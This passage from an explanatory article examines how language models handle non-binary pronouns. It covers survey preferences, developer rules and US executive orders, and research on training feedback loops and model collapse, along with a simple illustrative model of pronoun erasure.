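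Answering questions about gender raises a different problem from writing about a person. *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter* recommends that developers give up "value-neutral" answers, because presenting all sides can validate transphobia. Ungless and colleagues asked respondents about four disputed topics, and 104 people answered.

| Topic | Refuse | Both sides, neutrally | Both sides, supporting trans and non-binary people | Only the supportive side |
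|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of bathrooms | 4 | 21 | 50 | 29 |
| Sports categories | 6 | 27 | 54 | 17 |
| Medical care for under-18s | 6 | 23 | 48 | 27 |
| Whether trans identities are a fad | 6 | 20 | 46 | 32 |

Roughly seven in ten or more respondents wanted the model to support their side, but most of those still wanted it to explain the other side. Hardly anyone wanted a refusal. People who reject gender identity would presumably want the model to support the opposite side. A developer who wants both groups as customers therefore has a reason to choose the neutral option, which only about a fifth to a quarter of these respondents favoured.

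### Developers' rules and US federal orders

The leading developers' published rules generally favour neutrality. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to take an objective point of view by default, describe significant views fairly and follow users' instructions within limits set by OpenAI and the product's developer. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms instead of loaded ones and not volunteer opinions on the most heated political issues.

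Rules this general don't specify which pronoun is neutral. Some readers see writing "they" for a colleague who uses it as ordinary courtesy, while others see it as a political statement. In practice, the pronoun a model uses depends on the examples and ratings used in training, and companies publish few of those.

A US executive order of 20 January 2025, *Defending Women from Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth to the Federal Government*, recognises two sexes, male and female, and treats them as fixed. It bars federal policy from replacing sex with gender identity. Agencies must use "sex" instead of "gender" in their documents, and forms that ask for a person's sex may offer only "male" and "female", so non-binary people have no category of their own in federal records. The order applies to agencies, not to private companies, and doesn't mention language models.

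A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, of 23 July 2025, does concern language models. Under it, agencies may buy only models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order lists "transgenderism" among the concepts it objects to developers building into models, and criticizes a model that put avoiding misgendering above preventing a nuclear apocalypse. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

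Under that exception, a model that writes "they" because the user's text does would seem to comply with the order, but one trained to correct users who write "he" might not. The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

Executive orders last until a president revokes them or a court blocks them. Donald Trump, who signed both orders, was still in office in December 2026, so both should still bind federal agencies except where courts have intervened. Lawsuits have challenged parts of the first order, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court let the government enforce its passport rule while one of those lawsuits continued.

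Neither order stops a company from selling the public a chatbot that uses people's stated pronouns. The second could still influence such chatbots, because training one model for everybody is cheaper than training a separate one for the government. Researchers could look for that influence by running the same pronoun tests on models released before and after July 2025, though the many other changes developers make between versions could also affect the scores.

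## Whether model output feeds further erasure

People publish much of what models write, so other people read it and later models train on it. Dev and colleagues proposed in 2021 that non-binary people are caught in a cycle with four steps:

1. Models trained on text about men and women reproduce the misgendering and erasure in it.
2. Readers take the output for a "source of truth and scientific knowledge", a phrase the paper borrows from earlier research.
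3. Writers and other models absorb the same ideas, so non-binary characters appear as stereotypes or not at all.
4. The new text adds to the erasure, and the cycle starts again.

The paper introduces this cycle with the words "We posit" and does not measure it. Its experiments on GloVe and BERT cover only the first step and examine each model once. To show a cycle, researchers would have to follow text and models over several rounds and find that each round makes the next one worse.

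The proposal also combines two loops that need different evidence. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on how AI affects shared language, distinguishes a training loop, in which models learn from model output, from a social loop, in which people adopt the models' wording. The social loop can run even if nobody retrains a model.

### How much new text models write

Both loops depend on how much text in circulation comes from models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, studied 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training sets, and estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages from the same archive in July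 2026.

Old pages lower both figures, so studies of new pages give higher ones. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled newly published English websites from the Internet Archive. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports the search-marketing company Graphite's count of new articles.

| Count | Text examined | Share written or edited by AI |
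|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | about 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2025 to March 2026 | about half (mainly AI-written) |

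The gap between 24% and 10% is surprising because both teams used the same detection program, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector for English pages and corrected for the AI text that detectors miss, which probably explains part of the gap. The "over a third" figure is also less certain than it looks. The Pew Research Center, which published it, says that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and that those pages are not a random sample of the web.

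Estimates of the trend also differ. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Graphite found that the AI-generated share of new articles stopped growing in early 2025. These findings can both be right, because if models produce half of everything new, the share of all pages with AI text keeps rising for years.

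None of these figures measures the share of model text in the next training set. Developers choose which pages to keep, and AI text is less common on the best-connected websites (11.6%) than on the least connected (27.5%). Pages that a person wrote and a model only polished also count as AI text, and their pronouns may still be the writer's own.

### Training models on model output

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) examines what happens when models train on data that includes earlier models' output. In one example, two thirds of the women in a set of healthcare photos are nurses and one third are doctors, but the photos don't show which is which. A model that always gives the most probable label labels every woman a nurse. If people post photos with those labels and the next model trains on them, the share of women labeled as nurses in the data rises. A model that randomly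 chooses "nurse" two thirds of the time leaves that share unchanged.

The same goes for the unnamed librarian. If a model always writes the most probable pronoun, a rare one disappears in a single round, while random sampling keeps its frequency the same on average.

Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on how far the bias can drift. Let δ be the most bias that a model adds to its training data in one round. Then, after any number of rounds:

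total drift ≤ δ / (share of new examples that people labelled)

If δ is one percentage point, the total drift can't exceed two points when people label half of the new examples, or five points when they label a fifth. Fresh human data keeps the drift from growing without limit, provided that people's labels don't change and that models don't add more bias as the dataset grows.

The limit is not useful when δ is large. In one experiment, the researchers used photos of activities such as cooking, in categories where about 70% of the labels were female. They began with 20,000 examples and added 5,000 per round, retraining the model each time. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97% of people in these categories as female when it had supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when it had supplied half. In categories that leaned male, the share of people it labelled as male grew.

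Most of that rise came before any feedback. The first model, trained only on human labels, already labelled 90% of the people as female. Ordinary training had added 20 percentage points, and the feedback loop added another five to seven.

The result was milder for text. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences for 13 rounds, with the model supplying 80% of each round's new text. When it picked words at random from the likely ones, as chatbots usually do, 14.5% of its output was toxic at both the start and the end. With beam search, a method that looks for the most probable sentence, toxicity fell to 11.5%, but the text became repetitive. The average number of quotation marks, which the researchers used as a sign of repetition, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with random sampling.

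### The loss of rare cases

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes model collapse, in which a model trained on another model's output first loses rare cases and later produces text that hardly resembles the original data. Non-binary people are rare in training text, so the first stage is the one relevant to their erasure.

Part of the cause is chance. If a case makes up a share *q* of the text, the probability that a sample of *M* items contains none of it is:

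P(none) = (1 − q)^M

Suppose one pronoun in 3,300 is "xe", roughly its ratio to "he" in Wikipedia. A sample of 1,000 pronouns has a 74% chance of containing no "xe". The chance falls to 5% for a sample of 10,000 and to practically zero for a million. A model trained only on a sample without "xe" can't produce the word. *RAG Collapse* (2026) makes the same point with a die. If ten rolls include no 2 and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never land on 2 again.

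Web collections contain billions of words, so "xe" won't disappear from them by chance. That is more likely in the small datasets that developers use for fine-tuning and preference training. One of these had only 12 texts that mentioned trans or non-binary people.

At web scale, the more likely problem is that models favor probable words, which a larger sample doesn't fix. According to *ForTIFAI* (2025), a paper on preventing model collapse, this tendency would distort the output even of a model that had learned the true frequencies perfectly.

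Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a replacement for the whole dataset in blocks of 64 tokens, using beam search, and the next model trained on the replacement. The researchers repeated this for nine generations and tested each model on real articles by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 34 after training on real text and 20 to 28 points higher after training on generated text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

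When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation, the models became only slightly worse. They also trained these models for twice as many passes through the data, so the real text may not be the only reason. But later research also suggests that keeping real text helps. *Technohybridism* cites a 2024 finding that models can avoid collapse if developers add generated text to the real text instead of replacing it. New text on the web also adds to what is already there, so the experiment without real data is a poor model of the web.

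Shumailov and colleagues write that rare events "are often relevant to marginalized groups". That is a reasonable concern, but they did not count references to any group, so their experiment can't show that references to non-binary people disappear before references to other rare subjects do.

### Feedback and fairness

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) measured what happens to groups when models train on model output, though they studied images. They trained a chain of image generators, each on the previous one's output, along with classifiers that learned from earlier classifiers' labels. On CelebA, a celebrity photo dataset, accuracy fell by 15% and the smaller group vanished from the generated data. The harm was worse when more of the data was synthetic.

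Their simulations include a third process, in which people stop using a program that works badly for their group, and the next version then has less data from that group. This could affect non-binary people, since someone whom a writing assistant keeps misgendering has an obvious reason to switch it off. Wyllie and colleagues assumed that people would leave, so the simulation doesn't show how many actually do.

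Wyllie and colleagues also tested a remedy. For each batch of training data, a program drew a larger pool of examples and tried to fill equal quotas for every combination of group and label. This reduced the unfairness, but the program reuses examples from small groups more often, which exposes those groups to more labelling mistakes. It also needs data on who belongs to which group, and in ordinary text that would mean guessing people's gender. The researchers acknowledge that equal quotas are not a neutral ideal.

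The closest test on text is *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* by Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions, and then on biographies it had written. In one version, the same model kept training on its own output. In another, each round restarted from an earlier copy of the model, so only the generated text carried over. The model wrote either by continuing the opening of a real biography or by imitating three complete examples.

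The researchers then asked the model to pick the right profession for real biographies. The table shows their score for the gap in the model's success between men and women in the same profession. A higher score means a larger gap.

| Training and writing method | Before | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, real openings | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.90 | 19.38 |
| Same model, three examples | 13.18 | 16.36 | 15.64 | 13.45 |
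| Restarted model, real openings | 13.18 | 17.51 | 14.15 | 17.92 |
| Restarted model, three examples | 13.18 | 16.39 | 18.15 | 18.90 |

The gap widened in all four cases after one round, and in three of them it was still much wider after five. In the fourth, it rose to 18.82 in the second round and then fell almost to where it had started. By then the model's score on a general knowledge test had dropped from 42% to 25%, about what random guessing gives on four-choice questions. The narrower gap therefore probably reflects a general decline rather than a recovery, since a model that does badly at everything can fail men and women more equally.

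Proskurina and colleagues conclude that a model becomes less fair before it shows other signs of damage. The first round supports this, because the gap grew while the knowledge score barely changed. Their other evidence, that perplexity improved, is weaker because they measured it on each round's own training text, and generated text may be easier to predict.

The biographies are labeled only male or female, as are the photos that Taori and Hashimoto used. None of these feedback experiments reports results for non-binary pronouns or identities. They make it plausible that training on model output would reduce the use of "xe", but they don't show how large the effect would be.

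### Do people write what models write?

The social loop works only if readers trust model output or at least copy it. About half of US adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues, so many people see this output. Whether they trust it is less certain, since most US adults in a survey by Dolezal and colleagues believed that AI text was making factual errors online more common. But people often can't tell which text came from a model, and they can pick up a habit of wording without believing what the text says.

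Writing assistants can influence people more directly. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

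Text suggestions can also change people's writing style without promoting an opinion. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) found that people who saw suggested words while captioning photos wrote shorter captions, with fewer words that the system had not predicted. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied 118 people in India and the United States writing about cultural topics, and found that the suggestions moved Indian participants towards American writing styles.

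These experiments were not about pronouns for non-binary people. Researchers could easily adapt one by asking people to write about a colleague who uses "they", first with an assistant that suggests "she" and then without it. The second piece of writing would show whether people keep using "she" once the suggestions stop.

Model output can contribute to erasure without changing people's lasting writing habits. When GPT-4o changed Thompson's "they" to "she", anyone who sent that rewrite would have used the wrong pronoun under their own name. Readers would have had no reason to suspect that a model made the change, and a program collecting training text could have taken it as human writing. This is the best-supported link between model errors and human text, although researchers have not counted how often people notice such changes before sending them.

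Evidence that people adopt words common in model output is harder to interpret. Bestvater and colleagues found that words such as "delve" and "testament" have more than doubled in frequency on the web since 2023, but their count includes pages that models wrote. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) found a similar jump in biomedical abstracts. They treat it as a sign that authors used a model on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

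Speech is a better test because people usually produce it themselves. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that speakers in recorded talks used words like "delve" more often after ChatGPT's release. Some may have been reading scripts that a model had drafted. Even if the effect is real, a change in the use of a fashionable verb is weak evidence about pronouns. Nobody is hurt or corrected when a speaker stops saying "delve", whereas a person who uses "xe" has a reason to keep using it and friends who will remember to use it too.

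Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written websites resembled each other more in meaning than other websites did, with an average similarity of 0.070 compared with 0.053. They found no significant loss of variety in style. Less varied subject matter could mean that non-binary people appear less often, but the researchers did not examine who appears in the text.

### A simple model of the loop

A small calculation can show which of these unknowns matter most. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast.

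Let *h* be a pronoun's share of all pronouns in human text, and *p* its share in the current training text. Let *m* be the fraction of the next training text that models write. Finally, let *r* be the rate at which models reproduce the pronoun. If *r* is 0.5, they use it half as often as their training text does. The next share is then:

p(next) = (1 − m)h + m·r·p

The first part comes from people and the second from models. The share stops changing when p(next) equals *p*, which happens at:

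p = (1 − m)h / (1 − m·r)

If *m* and *r* are both 0.5 and the pronoun starts at its human share, it falls to 75% of that share after one round, 69% after two and 67% after three, then settles at two thirds. The table gives the final level for other values of *m* and *r*, as a percentage of the human share.

| Rate of reproduction (r) | 24% model text | 50% model text | 90% model text |
|---|---|---|---|
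| 0.1 | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 67% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 91% | 53% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 103% | 111% | 1,000% |

With *r* below 1, the pronoun becomes rarer but never disappears, because people keep using it. If models write 24% of text, as they do today, the pronoun would keep more than three quarters of its share in human writing even if models almost never used it. If models wrote 90% of text, underusing the pronoun by a tenth would nearly halve its share, and overusing it by a tenth would make it ten times as common.

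No one has measured *r* for any non-binary pronoun, and it surely varies with the task. It may be close to 1 when a user has stated a pronoun and a good chatbot repeats it. In model-written stories from 2023, non-binary characters appeared about a tenth as often as non-binary people do in the population, but estimating *r* would require a comparison with human fiction. *r* can also exceed 1, as it probably did when GPT-4o made 29% of its invented personas non-binary.

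### If people follow what they read

The calculation so far assumes that human usage stays the same whatever models write. Suppose instead that writers move a tenth of the way from their current habits towards the text around them in every round:

h(next) = 0.9h + 0.1p

With *m* and *r* at 0.5, the pronoun's share of all text falls to 53% of its starting level after ten rounds and 15% after 50, and it never levels off above zero. People's own usage also falls, to 76% and then 22%, so they stop replacing what the models leave out. This is the spiral Dev and colleagues had in mind, and even a slight tendency to imitate is enough to cause it.

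The spiral disappears under a slightly different assumption, in which writers are still influenced by a tenth but start each round from a fixed point instead of from last round's habits. The share then settles at 64%, just below the 67% it would reach with no imitation.

Which version fits better probably depends on what people are writing. Someone writing about a friend who uses "they" can check the pronoun against what they know of the friend, while someone inventing a nurse for a short story has only habit to guide them. If there is a spiral, it is therefore more likely in fiction, examples and writing about unnamed people than in writing about people the author knows.

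### Evidence against a spiral

Human usage has also been changing for reasons unrelated to language models. Newspapers relaxed their rules on singular "they" before the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster added its use for a non-binary person in 2019. In Pew surveys, the share of US adults who knew someone who used gender-neutral pronouns rose from 18% in 2018 to 26% in 2021.

All of this happened before ChatGPT, so it doesn't rule out an effect from chatbots since then. It is also evidence of acceptance and acquaintance, not of how often people write the word. Raw counts of "they" would not help, because most uses are plural. Neopronouns may not have shared in the growth at all.

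Growth in human use of a pronoun can outweigh the loop, however. If human use rises by 5% per round in the calculation with *m* and *r* at 0.5, the pronoun's share of all text dips at first but is back above its starting level by the ninth round, though it remains about a third below the human share throughout. Models would then slow the pronoun's spread without reversing it, and anyone who looked only at the rising total would miss their influence.

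Models have also become far better at using stated neopronouns as their output has spread across the web, which would be hard to explain if that output were steadily destroying their ability to use these words. But a model that uses stated pronouns perfectly can still write "he" or "she" when no pronoun is stated, and only that default behaviour contributes to the feedback loop.

Developers can weaken the training loop by keeping older human text, removing pages that a detector flags, or generating text that includes what the web lacks. Research that Proskurina and colleagues review suggests that the outcome depends on how developers generate the data and how much human text they keep. In the calculation, filtering lowers *m* and careful generation raises *r*. Developers can also lower *r* by generating text carelessly or choosing to leave non-binary people out.

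Researchers could now measure most of the missing values. Common Crawl has dated snapshots from before and after ChatGPT, and detectors can sort recent pages into probably human and probably AI-written. The best model in Hartmann's test made no errors on plural "they", so it could pick out singular uses with few false matches. Comparing similar kinds of page would show how often people and models each use singular "they", and whether people's usage has changed since 2022. Showing that models caused any change would still require an experiment with writers.
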